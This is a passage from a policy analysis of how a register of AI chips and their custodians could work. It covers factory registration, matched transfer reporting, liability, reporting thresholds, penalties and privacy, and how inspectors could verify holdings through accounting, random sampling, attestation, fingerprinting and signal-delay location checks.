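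An authority could respond by requiring custodians to hold assets in proportion to their chips, or by making the owner and the ultimate parent pay when a custodian fails. Both measures would help, though the second partly gives up the idea of a single accountable party. The objection matters little for the cloud companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, because they generally run their own chips and cannot easily disappear. It matters much more for a small foreign buyer whose parent is beyond the authority's reach. The only sanction left is to refuse the buyer more chips, which would not deter a firm set up for a single purchase.

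## How would a register of chips and custodians work?

Once the law defines a chip's custodian, a register has to record every change of custodian from the factory to the scrapyard. The factory is the easiest place to start because few companies make AI chips. A trusted count of new chips also gives officials a total to check later entries against.

### Registration at the factory

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a register that tracks chips from production to destruction with nuclear material accountancy, in which states keep a running balance of their uranium and plutonium. Belfield considers the chip supply chain even narrower than the nuclear one. Each good covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main club of nuclear exporters, has six to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have one to three.

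Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough for a basic register: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes chips for most American designers, so its reports would cover much of the world's production. However, the six do not include the distributors, resellers and neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) that handle many chips after they leave the factory. Convergence Analysis found in 2024 that NVIDIA and AMD had over 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, and that most other designers rented out access to their chips rather than selling them. The US government could therefore enforce registration at manufacture by working with two or three companies.

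A factory could try to make chips without reporting them. Sastry and colleagues call such chips "ghost chips", after "ghost guns", which are privately made and have no serial numbers. They think ghost chips are unlikely, but suggest detecting them by fitting instruments to the production machines and looking for undeclared purchases of materials. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that chipmakers log every batch of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips, so that regulators can compare the log with factory output and shipping data. Shavit suggests tracking sales of lithography equipment, the machines that print the chips, to find undeclared factories.

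### From wafer to scrap

The table shows how reporting might work for an eight-chip server. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Step | Who reports, and by when | What they file | When responsibility passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The factory, every week | Number of wafers, chip design, designer's name | When the packaging firm confirms the wafers |
| Packaging and testing | The packaging firm, within 7 days | A number, model and performance rating for each working chip, and a count of rejects | When the designer or server builder confirms the chip numbers |
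| Server assembly | The server builder, within 7 days | The server's number and the eight chip numbers inside | No change |
| Distribution | The sender on dispatch, the receiver within 5 days of delivery | Server numbers, both companies' names, dates | When the receiver confirms |
| First operation | The data-centre operator, within 30 days of delivery | Chip numbers read from the running servers; owner, operator and ultimate parent | No change, because the operator accepted the servers on delivery |
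| Resale | Seller and buyer, within 5 days of delivery | Server or chip numbers, new owner, operator and ultimate parent | When the new custodian confirms |
| Lease | Owner and lessee, within 5 days | Names, contract dates, who holds the administrator accounts | When the lessee confirms, if it takes over the accounts |
| Repair | The custodian, on sending the chip away and on its return | Chip number, workshop, number of any replacement | No change, unless the workshop keeps the chip and confirms this |
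| Loss or theft | The custodian, within 2 days of discovery | Chip numbers, date of the last count, police report | It doesn't pass |
| Destruction | Custodian and recycler, within 7 days | Chip numbers, method, evidence | It ends when officials accept the evidence |

Chips get individual numbers at packaging because a wafer holds many chips and some of them don't work. Suppose a factory sends out 100 wafers with room for 60 chips each, and the packaging firm registers 4,800 working chips. The firm still has to account for 1,200 rejects. If nobody examined the rejects, the firm could report good chips as faulty and sell them secretly. The count also has to allow for packages that join several pieces of silicon, as NVIDIA's recent designs do.

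Most makers already give their chips serial numbers, but a register needs numbers that are hard to remove or copy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a cryptographic identifier embedded in the hardware or linked to the firmware, the basic software that controls the chip. Sastry and colleagues mention fingerprinting each chip by tiny physical differences that arise in manufacture, but consider how to mark chips cheaply and reliably an open question. A register could start with ordinary serial numbers, though they would make an inspector's work harder.

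From assembly onwards, companies can report whole servers. A distributor that receives a sealed crate scans the number on the outside, and the register looks up the eight chips that the server builder linked to it. This saves a lot of work, but the distributor accepts chips it has never seen. The company that switches the servers on is the first that can easily read the chip numbers, so the table includes a second report within 30 days of delivery. If a reading shows seven of the expected numbers and one unexpected number, somebody opened the server on the way.

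Repairs and scrapping need particular care because a custodian could use either to remove a chip from the register without selling it. A custodian could send a working chip to a friendly workshop and never ask for it back, so the register should put a time limit on repairs and treat a chip as missing after that. Falsely reporting that a chip had been destroyed would be even simpler. Shavit suggests an investigation whenever one owner loses a large number of chips or destroys them beyond recognition. The register should also permanently keep the identifying numbers of destroyed chips, so that officials notice if one of those chips turns up in a working server.

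### Matched reporting

Under matched reporting, the seller and the buyer must both report a sale, and the register compares the chip numbers on their two lists. Custody passes to the buyer for chips that appear on both lists. Any other chips stay with the seller, and the register alerts an official. If only the seller had to report, it could name a buyer that had never heard of the chips, and if only the buyer had to, it could leave the chips in the seller's name by not filing.

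Suppose a server builder, the assembler, makes 1,024 servers with eight chips each, for a total of 8,192 chips. It sells them to a distributor, which confirms every server. The distributor sells them to a neocloud and reports sending all 1,024. The neocloud confirms only 1,016 servers, or 8,128 chips.

| Event | Assembler | Distributor | Neocloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assembler registers the servers | 8,192 | 0 | 0 |
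| The distributor confirms delivery | 0 | 8,192 | 0 |
| The distributor reports sending them on | 0 | 8,192 | 0 |
| The neocloud confirms 1,016 servers | 0 | 64 | 8,128 |

The distributor remains the last confirmed custodian of 64 chips, or eight servers. These chips make up less than 1% of the order, but at $30,000 each they are worth $1.92 million. Because the companies filed individual numbers, officials know which eight servers to look for. If the companies had filed only totals, a buyer could have hidden the gap by adding eight older servers to its count.

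The mismatch doesn't show what went wrong. The missing servers may be on a second lorry, or a warehouse worker may have missed a pallet. The distributor may have sold them to somebody else, or the neocloud may have received them and lied. The assembler may even have sent only 1,016 servers, and the distributor signed for 1,024 without counting. An official would ask for the delivery note, the invoice and the carrier's records. If the neocloud paid for 1,024 servers and never complained, its claim to have received fewer looks doubtful.

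Matched reporting cannot detect a lie that both companies tell. If the distributor diverts eight servers and the neocloud agrees to confirm all 1,024, the lists match and the register shows no problem. But the neocloud has accepted responsibility for 64 chips that it doesn't have, and would have to explain their absence at the next inspection. It would probably charge a lot for taking that risk, which makes diversion more expensive by an amount that depends on how likely an inspection is.

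### Liability of the last recorded holder

Under Belfield's rule, the latest holder is responsible for a diverted chip, so the distributor in the example has to account for the 64 chips even if officials never find out who took them. It therefore has good reason to count the servers before signing for them and to choose a reliable carrier. It might also hand over the servers only to a buyer that confirms receipt immediately.

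On its own, the rule can be unfair to the sender. A buyer could keep eight servers and refuse to confirm them, leaving the distributor responsible for hardware it had delivered. The register therefore needs a procedure for disputes. After the five days allowed for confirmation, the distributor could submit a signed delivery note, and an official would decide who had custody. The parties could also have a bank hold the payment until the buyer confirmed. The maker could refuse to service the eight servers until the dispute was settled, which would give an honest buyer a reason to file correctly.

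Theft is harder to deal with. If the last holder were always liable, a company that lost chips in a burglary would pay the same penalty as one that sold them to smugglers, but if a police report were enough to escape liability, smugglers would stage burglaries. A reasonable compromise is to require the custodian to explain every loss and produce its records, but to reduce the penalty if it reported the loss quickly and had taken sensible precautions. The burden of proof should fall on the custodian, which ought to be able to show how it guarded its chips.

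### How the published designs differ

Published designs for a register all include numbered chips and reported transfers, but they differ on which authority would keep the register, and only some record location. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) has the strictest location requirements. It describes a hypothetical treaty under which states would report their advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to an international organisation.

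| Design | What it records | Who keeps it | Location? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Each chip's number and owner | Probably a group of governments | No |
| Sastry and colleagues | Transfers reported by producers, sellers and resellers | Left open | Not among the items reported |
| Convergence Analysis | Registration at manufacture, then transfers | BIS | Not among the items reported |
| Belfield | Chip numbers, owners and transfers, from factory to destruction | The United States and its allies | Only later, through features built into chips |
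| Scher and Thiergart | Chips held by each owner or operator | A central regulator | Yes |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Owner, transfers and declared purpose | An international body | Yes, the place of use |
| *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* | Chip numbers, specifications and existence | An international organisation | Yes |

Most designs that omit location concern export controls or domestic rules, while most treaty designs include it. Shavit's treaty design omits it because the owner would have to produce whichever chips the inspectors sampled. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* would go beyond recording addresses and require states to keep data-centre chips in production plants, data centres, storage sites or destruction facilities, except for limited periods in transit. A custody record could not show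 whether a state was obeying this rule.

Adding location doesn't make a register much harder to set up, at least in theory. Scher and Thiergart rate a register of owners and locations as highly feasible, and estimate that it could be ready in under a year with strong political support. Checking that the entries are true is much harder than setting up the database.

Who keeps the register affects who will cooperate. BIS already knows the main sellers, but a foreign company may object to reporting its purchases to an American agency. An international body would be more acceptable to other countries. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* concedes that such a body might lack formal power over states and would have to publish warnings and rely on national regulators and suppliers to act on them.

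Separate national registers would avoid some of these objections and would be closer to nuclear practice, in which governments keep their own accounts and report to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But matched reporting works across borders only if the registers exchange data. If a distributor in Singapore filed in one register and a neocloud in Malaysia filed in another, nobody would notice the missing 64 chips until officials compared the two lists.

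*Keep the Future Human* (2023) also uses the term "custodians", but its custodians would report how much computation they perform, both to agencies in their own country and to an international office. Officials would learn how chips are used as well as who has them, though the reporting would be much more intrusive.

### Which chips and buyers to exempt

A register needs a threshold for which chips are powerful enough to count as AI chips. Scher and Thiergart borrow the US export-control criteria, which are based on total performance, performance density and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. The register also needs a threshold for how many chips a holder can have before it must report. Shavit would exempt individuals who buy data-centre chips, as long as they hold only a small share of the total.

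People could evade a reporting threshold by splitting chips among many companies. If the threshold were 16 chips, 100 companies with 15 each could hold 1,500 without reporting any. Training a large model this way would be inconvenient, because widely scattered chips work together less efficiently. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that an evader would therefore need more chips in total, which would be harder to hide from a register with broad coverage. But improved software can combine different kinds of chips in one job, so a company could add older, unregistered chips to its registered ones and carry out a larger training run than the regulator thought possible.

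Better algorithms also make a fixed threshold less useful over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the cluster size officials have to monitor shrinks at the same rate. On that trend, a limit equal to 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would have to drop below a single H100 within three years to offer the same protection. The paper acknowledges that this would eventually mean monitoring ordinary computers, which it describes as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. It therefore proposes restricting research into better algorithms, a far more drastic measure than a register.

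*The Closing Window* (2026) instead proposes that governments limit small buyers' direct chip purchases and encourage them to rent from cloud companies. It warns that governments would find it much harder to regain control of AI hardware if many small holders owned it. The proposal would leave fewer holders for the register to track, but it would make small firms and universities depend more on a few large companies, some of which compete with them.

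A milder solution is to exempt small buyers but not their suppliers. A shop that sold four chips to a university would record the sale and the buyer's name, and the university would not have to file any reports. If the chips later appeared in a large cluster, officials could trace them back to the university. Sellers would also be the first to notice if 100 new companies each ordered 15 chips for the same delivery address.

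### Penalties and running costs

A penalty has to cost more than a company can expect to gain by breaking the rules. Suppose a distributor can earn an extra $10,000 per chip by diverting the 64 chips, or $640,000 in total, and has a one-in-four chance of being caught. Leaving aside the risk to its reputation, a fine deters the distributor only if it exceeds $2.56 million, or $40,000 per chip. Better records would raise the chance of detection, so a lower fine would be enough.

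*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes penalties beyond fines, including letting customs officers seize undeclared chips and letting governments cut off an offender's access to firmware updates, design software, cloud services and electricity. Such measures could ruin a company that had only made a mistake, so penalties should range from a warning for a late form to severe sanctions for deliberate concealment. The authority also has to avoid punishing honesty, because few custodians would report a theft if doing so brought the same fine as hiding it.

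Objections to the register's cost apply more to staff than to computers. Suppose makers sell five million AI chips a year, in 625,000 servers that each change hands three times. The register would have to compare reports for 1.875 million server transfers, which a modest database could handle. If 0.1% of them failed to match and each case took an official two days, the register would need about 17 full-time investigators, or about 170 if the error rate were 1%. Clear forms and automatic scanning could therefore save more money, by reducing errors, than cheaper software would. Inspections would add considerably to these staff numbers, which cover only mismatches.

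Convergence Analysis described BIS as severely underfunded and warned that it might be unable to enforce a register without extra money. A president could order BIS to create a register, but Congress would usually have to approve the additional funding. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) reports researchers' argument that more investment in enforcing AI chip controls "could likely pay for itself" through fines. These fines go to the federal government, though, so BIS would still need Congress to fund the work. Income from fines would also fall if the register deterred offences. A registration fee would provide steadier income. Even $10 on each of five million chips would raise $50 million a year, and would add very little to a price of $30,000.

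The same researchers proposed rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on the US financial regulator's scheme, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalty. For a fine of $2.56 million, that would be $256,000 to $768,000. The rewards would be particularly useful against the collusion that matched reporting misses, because a warehouse worker at the neocloud would know that eight servers had never arrived.

### Secrecy, civil liberties and security

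A company's chip purchases can reveal its plans. If a competitor learned that an AI developer's cloud supplier had just accepted 50,000 chips, it could guess that a large training run was coming. Sastry and colleagues warn that reports on computing use collected by a regulator would be an exceptionally attractive target for spies, and that staff moving between the regulator and rival companies could take secrets with them. A custody register would contain less about how companies use their chips, but it would show the size and timing of every order.

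The usual way to address confidentiality concerns is to collect less information and restrict access to it. Matched reporting doesn't require prices, software details or the names of the people who use the chips. Each company could see only its own entries and those it had to confirm, while other governments could receive national totals. Defenders of a public register would object that secrecy prevents researchers and journalists from spotting false entries. Publishing totals after a delay would partly address this objection.

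Sastry and colleagues ask whether corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a register, and reply that governments already track many economic transactions. For instance, a US business that receives more than $10,000 in cash from a sale must report it to the tax authority. They would also limit tracking to chips or quantities that rarely involve private individuals. This limit is a good answer to worries about personal privacy, because very few people keep data-centre servers at home. Their reply doesn't fully answer the worry about political misuse, because existing government tracking is a weak argument for adding more.

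Convergence Analysis argues that a register would not slow innovation, because it imposes no limits on anyone, but would make later limits on computing power easier to introduce. A government that knew who held every chip could ration chips fairly, or it could misuse the register to deny them to universities and newspapers that criticised it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends narrow legal powers, multilateral control and openness about how officials use those powers. It also argues that uncontrolled AI development carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule, but this will persuade only readers who share its view of superintelligence. Legal limits on the use of the register and a right of appeal would be useful whether or not that view is correct.

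The database also needs protection. Hoefer and *AI Model Registries* (2024) both warn that recorded locations could make data centres targets. Even without addresses, the distributor's report in the worked example would show a thief that chips worth about $246 million were on their way to a named company, and shipping data might reveal the route. Officials could reduce the risk by keeping open transfers confidential and storing them separately from completed ones.

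An intruder who could change entries would be more dangerous than one who could only read them. They could hide a diversion and frame an innocent custodian by changing the register to move 64 chips from one company's name to another's. A common defence is a log that only allows users to add entries. Each new entry includes a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later changes easy to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to use a blockchain, a shared log of this type with copies held by many parties. This kind of log doesn't show whether a report was true when it was added, so it can't replace checks on the chips themselves.

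## How could an inspector check the register?

A register can be wrong even when every seller's report matches the buyer's. Both companies may have told the same lie, or a custodian may have secretly sold chips since its last report. An inspector can look for such errors in four ways: balancing the custodian's account, examining a random sample of chips, testing whether each chip is the one in the register, and collecting evidence that the custodian doesn't control.

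### Balancing the account

The accounting method that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for uranium and plutonium suits chips well. Inspectors take the stock at the last count, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with a new count:

Unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing count

Suppose a cloud company had 20,000 chips at the start of the year, received 8,000, and sold or scrapped 3,500. It should now have 20,000 + 8,000 − 3,500 = 24,500. If the inspector counts 24,380, then 120 chips are missing, enough to fill 15 eight-chip servers.

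The company's own staff can count the chips. In nuclear inspections, the operator takes the inventory and inspectors verify it. The inspectors also update the account from delivery notes and other records, so that the previous day's shipment doesn't look like a theft. Chip inspectors would have to update the register in the same way, because a register that allows companies several days to report a sale is always slightly out of date.

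Chips are easier to account for than much nuclear material because people can count them. For separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects no gap between the records and the count, and investigates any it finds. For powders and liquids it expects some gap, because nobody can measure them exactly. At a plutonium reprocessing plant, the expected uncertainty is 1% (one standard deviation). If chip counts were that uncertain, a company that should have 24,500 chips could easily appear to be 245 short, and a shortfall of 120 would mean little. Because chips can be counted exactly, the company has to explain all 120.

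As in matched reporting, inspectors need to compare each chip's number as well as the totals. If 30 of the 24,380 chips do not belong to the company's account, then 150 registered chips are missing, although the totals differ by only 120.

For nuclear accounting, the IAEA divides a country into "material balance areas", each typically a facility or part of one, and operators record whatever enters or leaves an area. A custody account would cover a company rather than a place, so the company would not have to record moving a server from Dublin to Frankfurt. This would save paperwork, but it would also let the company show inspectors the same chips twice. It could present a full hall in Dublin on Monday, then move 120 of the chips to Frankfurt and present them there on Thursday, relabelled as chips that are missing.

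Inspectors could prevent this by visiting both sites on the same day, which takes more people, or by sealing the racks they have counted. The IAEA uses seals and cameras to track items between visits and make sure that inspectors count each one only once. Some of its seals are simple numbered devices, while others run on batteries, log every opening and can report remotely. Seals would be harder to use on AI racks, because technicians have to open the racks for repairs. One US supercomputing centre recorded a GPU replacement rate of 0.45% a year. At that rate, more than a quarter of 72-chip racks would need at least one new GPU each year, and fans, cables and memory fail too.

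A company's account can balance and still be incomplete. If the company bought 2,000 chips and never reported them, they would be missing from both its receipts and its count. The seller's account should then show a gap, unless the chips were never entered in the register at all.

### Inspecting a random sample

Shavit expects an inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so checking all 24,500 every year could take about 25 inspectors. Checking a random sample takes much less work.

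Suppose a fraction f of a company's registered chips is missing. If an inspector picks one chip number at random from the register, the chance that the chip is present is 1 − f. The chance that n randomly picked chips are all present is about (1 − f)^n. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip, the inspector needs (1 − f)^n to be 5%, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), or roughly 3 divided by f.

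| Missing chips | Share missing (f) | Sample for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 245 of 24,500 | 1% | About 300 |
| 120 of 24,500 | 0.49% | About 610 |
| 24 or 25 of 24,500 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 120 of 1,000,000 | 0.012% | About 25,000 |

The number of chips an inspector needs to sample depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on how many the company has. Detecting a 1% gap takes a sample of about 300, whether the company has 25,000 chips or a million. But 120 missing chips are much harder to find in a larger company. A sample of 300 from a million chips would have less than a 4% chance of including one of them. A very large cloud company could therefore lose or sell a few servers with little risk that sampling would reveal it.

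The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the chips at random, that the company can't fill a gap before the visit, and that the inspector always recognises a fake. If one fake in five passed, the sample for a 1% gap would have to grow from about 300 chips to about 373. A clean result shows only that a gap of the chosen size is unlikely, so an inspector who finds all 300 chips in place can't rule out that 50 others are missing.

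Chips also sit in servers, so they often disappear together. Suppose a smuggler has taken 1% of a company's servers, chips included. An inspector who opens 38 servers and reads the numbers on all eight chips in each has examined 304 chips but made only 38 independent checks, because the chips in a server are either all present or all missing. The chance of detection is about 32%. Checking one chip in each of 300 servers would raise it to 95%. Inspectors don't know in advance whether a cheat removes whole servers or single chips, so they should spread the sample over as many servers as possible, even though opening 300 machines takes longer than opening 38.

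An authority can also spread the sample over time. If the gap persists, checking 100 chips on each of three visits gives the same overall chance of detection as checking 300 on one visit, and inspectors will probably find a large gap on the first visit.

Shavit uses similar mathematics to calculate how many chips inspectors would need to examine to detect a forbidden training run. He replaces the missing share with the share of the company's chips that the run used, multiplied by the chance that a chip kept a trace of it. In his example, each chip saves a trace about once every ten days, so about 95% of the chips involved would have one after a month. For a year-long run of about 10^25 operations at a company with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. A run about 13 times larger would use more of the company's chips, so examining 60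 a year would be enough.

These numbers support Belfield's view that random audits need not check every chip or every seller, because a data centre that can train a frontier model needs so many chips. Shavit estimates that a worldwide inspectorate looking for training runs of about 10^25 operations would need about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. Neither argument helps much with a small diversion. To find 15 missing servers in a fleet of a million chips, an authority needs other evidence of where to look.

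### Testing a chip's identity

An inspector who finds a chip in the right rack must still confirm that it is the registered one. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company send its inventory, with serial numbers and a map of the racks, before the visit. Inspectors would then read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips. BIS often lacks a suitable list to compare them with. Its export filings show what companies have shipped in total over the years, which can differ from what a site holds today, and its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. However, data centres in the Data Center Validated End User programme must keep such logs and report twice a year.

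Labels are easy to copy. US prosecutors allege that smugglers in one recent case prepared non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and examine its labels for tampering. Many chips also carry a permanent serial number that software can read. This number is harder to fake than a sticker, but a dishonest operator might alter the software that reports it.

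A signed challenge is a stronger test. The maker gives each chip a secret key that should never leave it, and records a matching public key. To test the chip, the inspector sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. Each test uses a new number, so a copy of an earlier answer won't pass. The signed answer is a form of attestation, a report that a chip produces about its identity or state.

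An authority could send every registered chip an attestation challenge each month without visiting any sites. Chips in storage and machines without an internet connection couldn't reply, so a missing reply would justify further questions but wouldn't prove that a chip had been sold. Attestation needs a working chip and takes more effort on site than reading serial numbers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors read serial numbers first and use attestation to confirm the result.

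The weak point is the secret key. Scher and Thiergart note that NVIDIA's H100 has one, but doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a capable government. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, explain that NVIDIA did not design its security system to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. An attacker might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope, and another computer could then answer in place of a chip that had left the building.

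Shavit accepts that anyone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its attestation, but points out that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could see. Remote challenges therefore work better when the authority sometimes asks to see the chip itself.

Sastry and colleagues mention marking chips by a physical fingerprint, which would not depend on a key. Tee and Happel's program makes the many processors inside a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies slightly between GPUs, and the pattern of results serves as a fingerprint. Before selling each chip, the maker would record several fingerprints, each from a different starting number. An inspector could later choose one of these numbers, have the chip run the program again and compare the result with the recorded fingerprint.

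Tee and Happel tested the method on 24 rented H200 GPUs, running it ten times on each GPU with each of two starting numbers, for 480 runs in all. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they ran the test twice and used the closer match, they identified the right GPU every time. If the 1.2% error rate for single runs carried over to inspections, a sample of 300 genuine chips would produce three or four false alarms, about as many as the number of missing chips in a sample that size when 1% are gone. Running the test twice would help, but 24 chips are far too few to show how it would perform on a million. They also leave open whether fingerprints survive transport and changes in temperature, and whether an attacker could simulate a chip fast enough to fool the test.

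Reuel and colleagues' computing puzzle uses the time data takes to travel between sites to test whether many chips are in one data centre. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a message and its reply take at least one millisecond between halls 100 km apart. If the puzzle required 10,000 such exchanges in sequence, the distance alone would add ten seconds. The test need not take long, and one minute on 8,192 chips costs about $410 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, although interrupting a large training run could cost more.

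A company might still pass by using faster or unregistered chips to do the work of the missing ones. O'Gara and colleagues propose research into whether encrypted connections between chips could help verify which chips belong to a cluster. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a working location test that placed a rented machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre. That is precise enough to tell distant cities apart, but not to show that two chips are in the same building.

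| Test | What a pass shows | How a cheat might pass | Readiness in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The label or software gives the registered number | Copy the label or alter the software | Usable now |
| Signed challenge | The answer comes from something that has the chip's key | Extract the key | Keys exist in current chips, but their resistance to physical attack is doubtful |
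| Physical fingerprint | The chip behaves like the one that the maker recorded | Simulate the chip | An experiment with 24 GPUs |
| Co-location puzzle | Enough computing power is close together | Use unregistered chips | A proposal |

### Evidence from outside the register

Balancing, sampling and identity tests all start from the register, so they can't find a chip that never entered it. Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the IAEA at first relied heavily on inspecting facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. A chip inspector could similarly use records that companies keep for other reasons.

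The most direct check uses sales records. An inspector can choose some chips at random and follow them from the maker's invoice through the carrier's tracking data to the warehouse receipt. Several independent firms write these documents, so a cheat has to forge more than one document or influence more than one firm. But Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low, because determined smugglers do forge papers and hide behind complicated company structures. They think the checks are most useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to forbidden customers.

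An inspector could also compare the register with the company's accounts and insurance records, though this check is rougher. At $30,000 each, 24,500 chips are worth $735 million. The company's accounts should show them as an asset, a lender may have a claim on them, and an insurer will usually want to know what it is covering. A company that secretly sold 120 chips would have to hide from its accountants that $3.6 million worth of equipment was missing. If it also misled a lender or an insurer, it could face a fraud case on top of any penalty for a false entry in the register. But accounts often combine chips with servers and network equipment, and some large companies carry part of the risk themselves instead of buying insurance. These records are therefore more useful for detecting large shortfalls, such as a building full of chips, than small ones, such as a pallet.

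Electricity use has the same limitation. Suppose each chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts. The company's 24,500 chips would draw up to 36.75 megawatts, and losing 120 would reduce this by 0.18 megawatts, or about half a percent, which ordinary changes in workload would hide. However, an inspector would have reason to doubt a site that claimed 24,500 busy chips but drew only five megawatts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as ready for this kind of rough check, but warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published the method's false alarm rate. The paper also rates cloud companies' billing records as ready to use. They already show chip types and hours, but each company's records cover only its own services, and none cover chips that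 a company runs for itself.

People who work with the chips may know more than any meter could show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as ways to learn from them. It describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to introduce, and a US bill would reward people who report violations of export controls. How well such programmes work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. Building a secret data centre for 20,000 chips involves hundreds of workers, any of whom might talk, whereas selling 15 servers could take only a manager and a driver. Interviewers can question employees separately and look for contradictions, though the paper warns that governments could abuse any lie-detection technology used.

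Chips that have already disappeared are also hard to find using outside evidence. Scher and Thiergart observe that lost or stolen AI chips are hard to distinguish from other computers at a distance. They think searching for secret data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they would trust it less than following chips from the factory. Small diversions are therefore hard to detect through sampling, power use or whistleblowers. A complete count by someone who knows which chips should be there has the best chance of catching one.

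### Why checking custody requires access to a place

None of the identity tests shows who controls a chip. If Company A secretly sells a server to Company B and leaves it in the same rack, its chips keep the same serial numbers and sign challenges with the same keys, and their fingerprints still match. Shavit writes that a matching serial number confirms that the company still owns the chip and has not secretly resold it. This is reasonable if the buyer would have taken the chip away, but not if the chip stays in place after the sale.

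To test control, an inspector could choose a chip at random and ask the custodian to shut it down within a few minutes. A company that had lost its administrator accounts would fail, but one that had sold the chip to a cooperative buyer would pass, because it could phone the buyer and ask for the shutdown. The inspector would therefore also have to look at contracts, administrator accounts and payments, especially who pays for the electricity and who receives the rent. Future chips might require an owner's key to run, so that selling a chip would involve handing over its key. Even then, a company could secretly share the key with somebody else.

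A physical check requires the inspector and the chip to be in the same place. If the inspector visits the chip, the custodian has to disclose an address. A visit abroad usually needs the host government's permission as well, so somebody must know at least the country beforehand. Video inspections remove the need to travel, but they still reveal the location because staff show the outside of the building as well as the racks. Avellar and Grunewald rate them less effective than visits because an operator could stage the scene or generate false video with AI. An auditor can make this harder by directing the person with the camera to an unexpected rack or having them hold up a code.

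Inspectors can also have chips sent to them. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests. BIS would select chip numbers from a register and give their holders perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. BIS could lend replacement chips in the meantime. The proposal is untried, but they rate it as highly effective, like an on-site visit. Shavit likewise suggests moving servers to a neutral site, after the company has removed any storage that holds its secrets. Either method lets an official examine a chip without learning its usual address. However, the short deadline works by limiting how far away the chip can have been, so a return request still reveals something about its location. A company with 24,500 chips could not send them all to an embassy, so return requests suit samples rather than full counts.

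Verifying custody therefore requires some location data, but the register does not have to contain it. A custodian could keep its own list of addresses and disclose a chip's address only when an inspector selects that chip.

A sealed list would stop a dishonest custodian from choosing a convenient address after an inspector had selected a chip. For each chip, the custodian would file a short code calculated from the chip's number, its address and a long random number. Nobody could work out the address from the code, but any other address would produce a different code. When an inspector selected a chip, the custodian would reveal only that chip's address and random number, and the inspector would repeat the calculation. Shavit proposes the same technique for keeping the details of training runs secret until a check. The authority would not hold a location record, but the custodian would still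 have to keep one and file a new code whenever a chip moved to another site.

An inspector who visited every chip in a random sample would also soon know all of the company's large data centres. By the same formula as for missing chips, a sample of 300 has only a 5% chance of missing a site that holds 1% of the company's chips, and practically no chance of missing one that holds 10%. Disclosing addresses only for sampled chips therefore protects small sites and the exact distribution of the hardware, but a company that wanted to hide a large site from the inspector would have to rely on return requests or a neutral site.

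Avellar and Grunewald would have inspectors take photographs marked with the time and place, and store them in a BIS database linked to each site's record. After a few years of inspections, that database would show where most of the large data centres are, creating the security risks that leaving addresses out of the register was supposed to avoid. To prevent this, an authority would have to delete the addresses, and the photographs that reveal them, once the time for disputing an inspection had passed.

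## What do location checks show, and what do they miss?

An authority can also check a chip's location without anyone on site, by timing how long the chip takes to answer a message. Researchers call this delay-based or ping-based location verification. It adds timing to the signed challenge that an inspector would use to test a chip's identity.

### How signal delay limits distance

The check uses a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location. It sends the chip a new random number to sign and starts a timer. When the signed answer arrives, the landmark stops the timer, checks the signature and converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

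The conversion is d ≤ v × t / 2, where d is the distance to the chip, v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. The time is halved because the signal travels both ways. Light covers about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so the same reply time gives a limit of 1,000 km.

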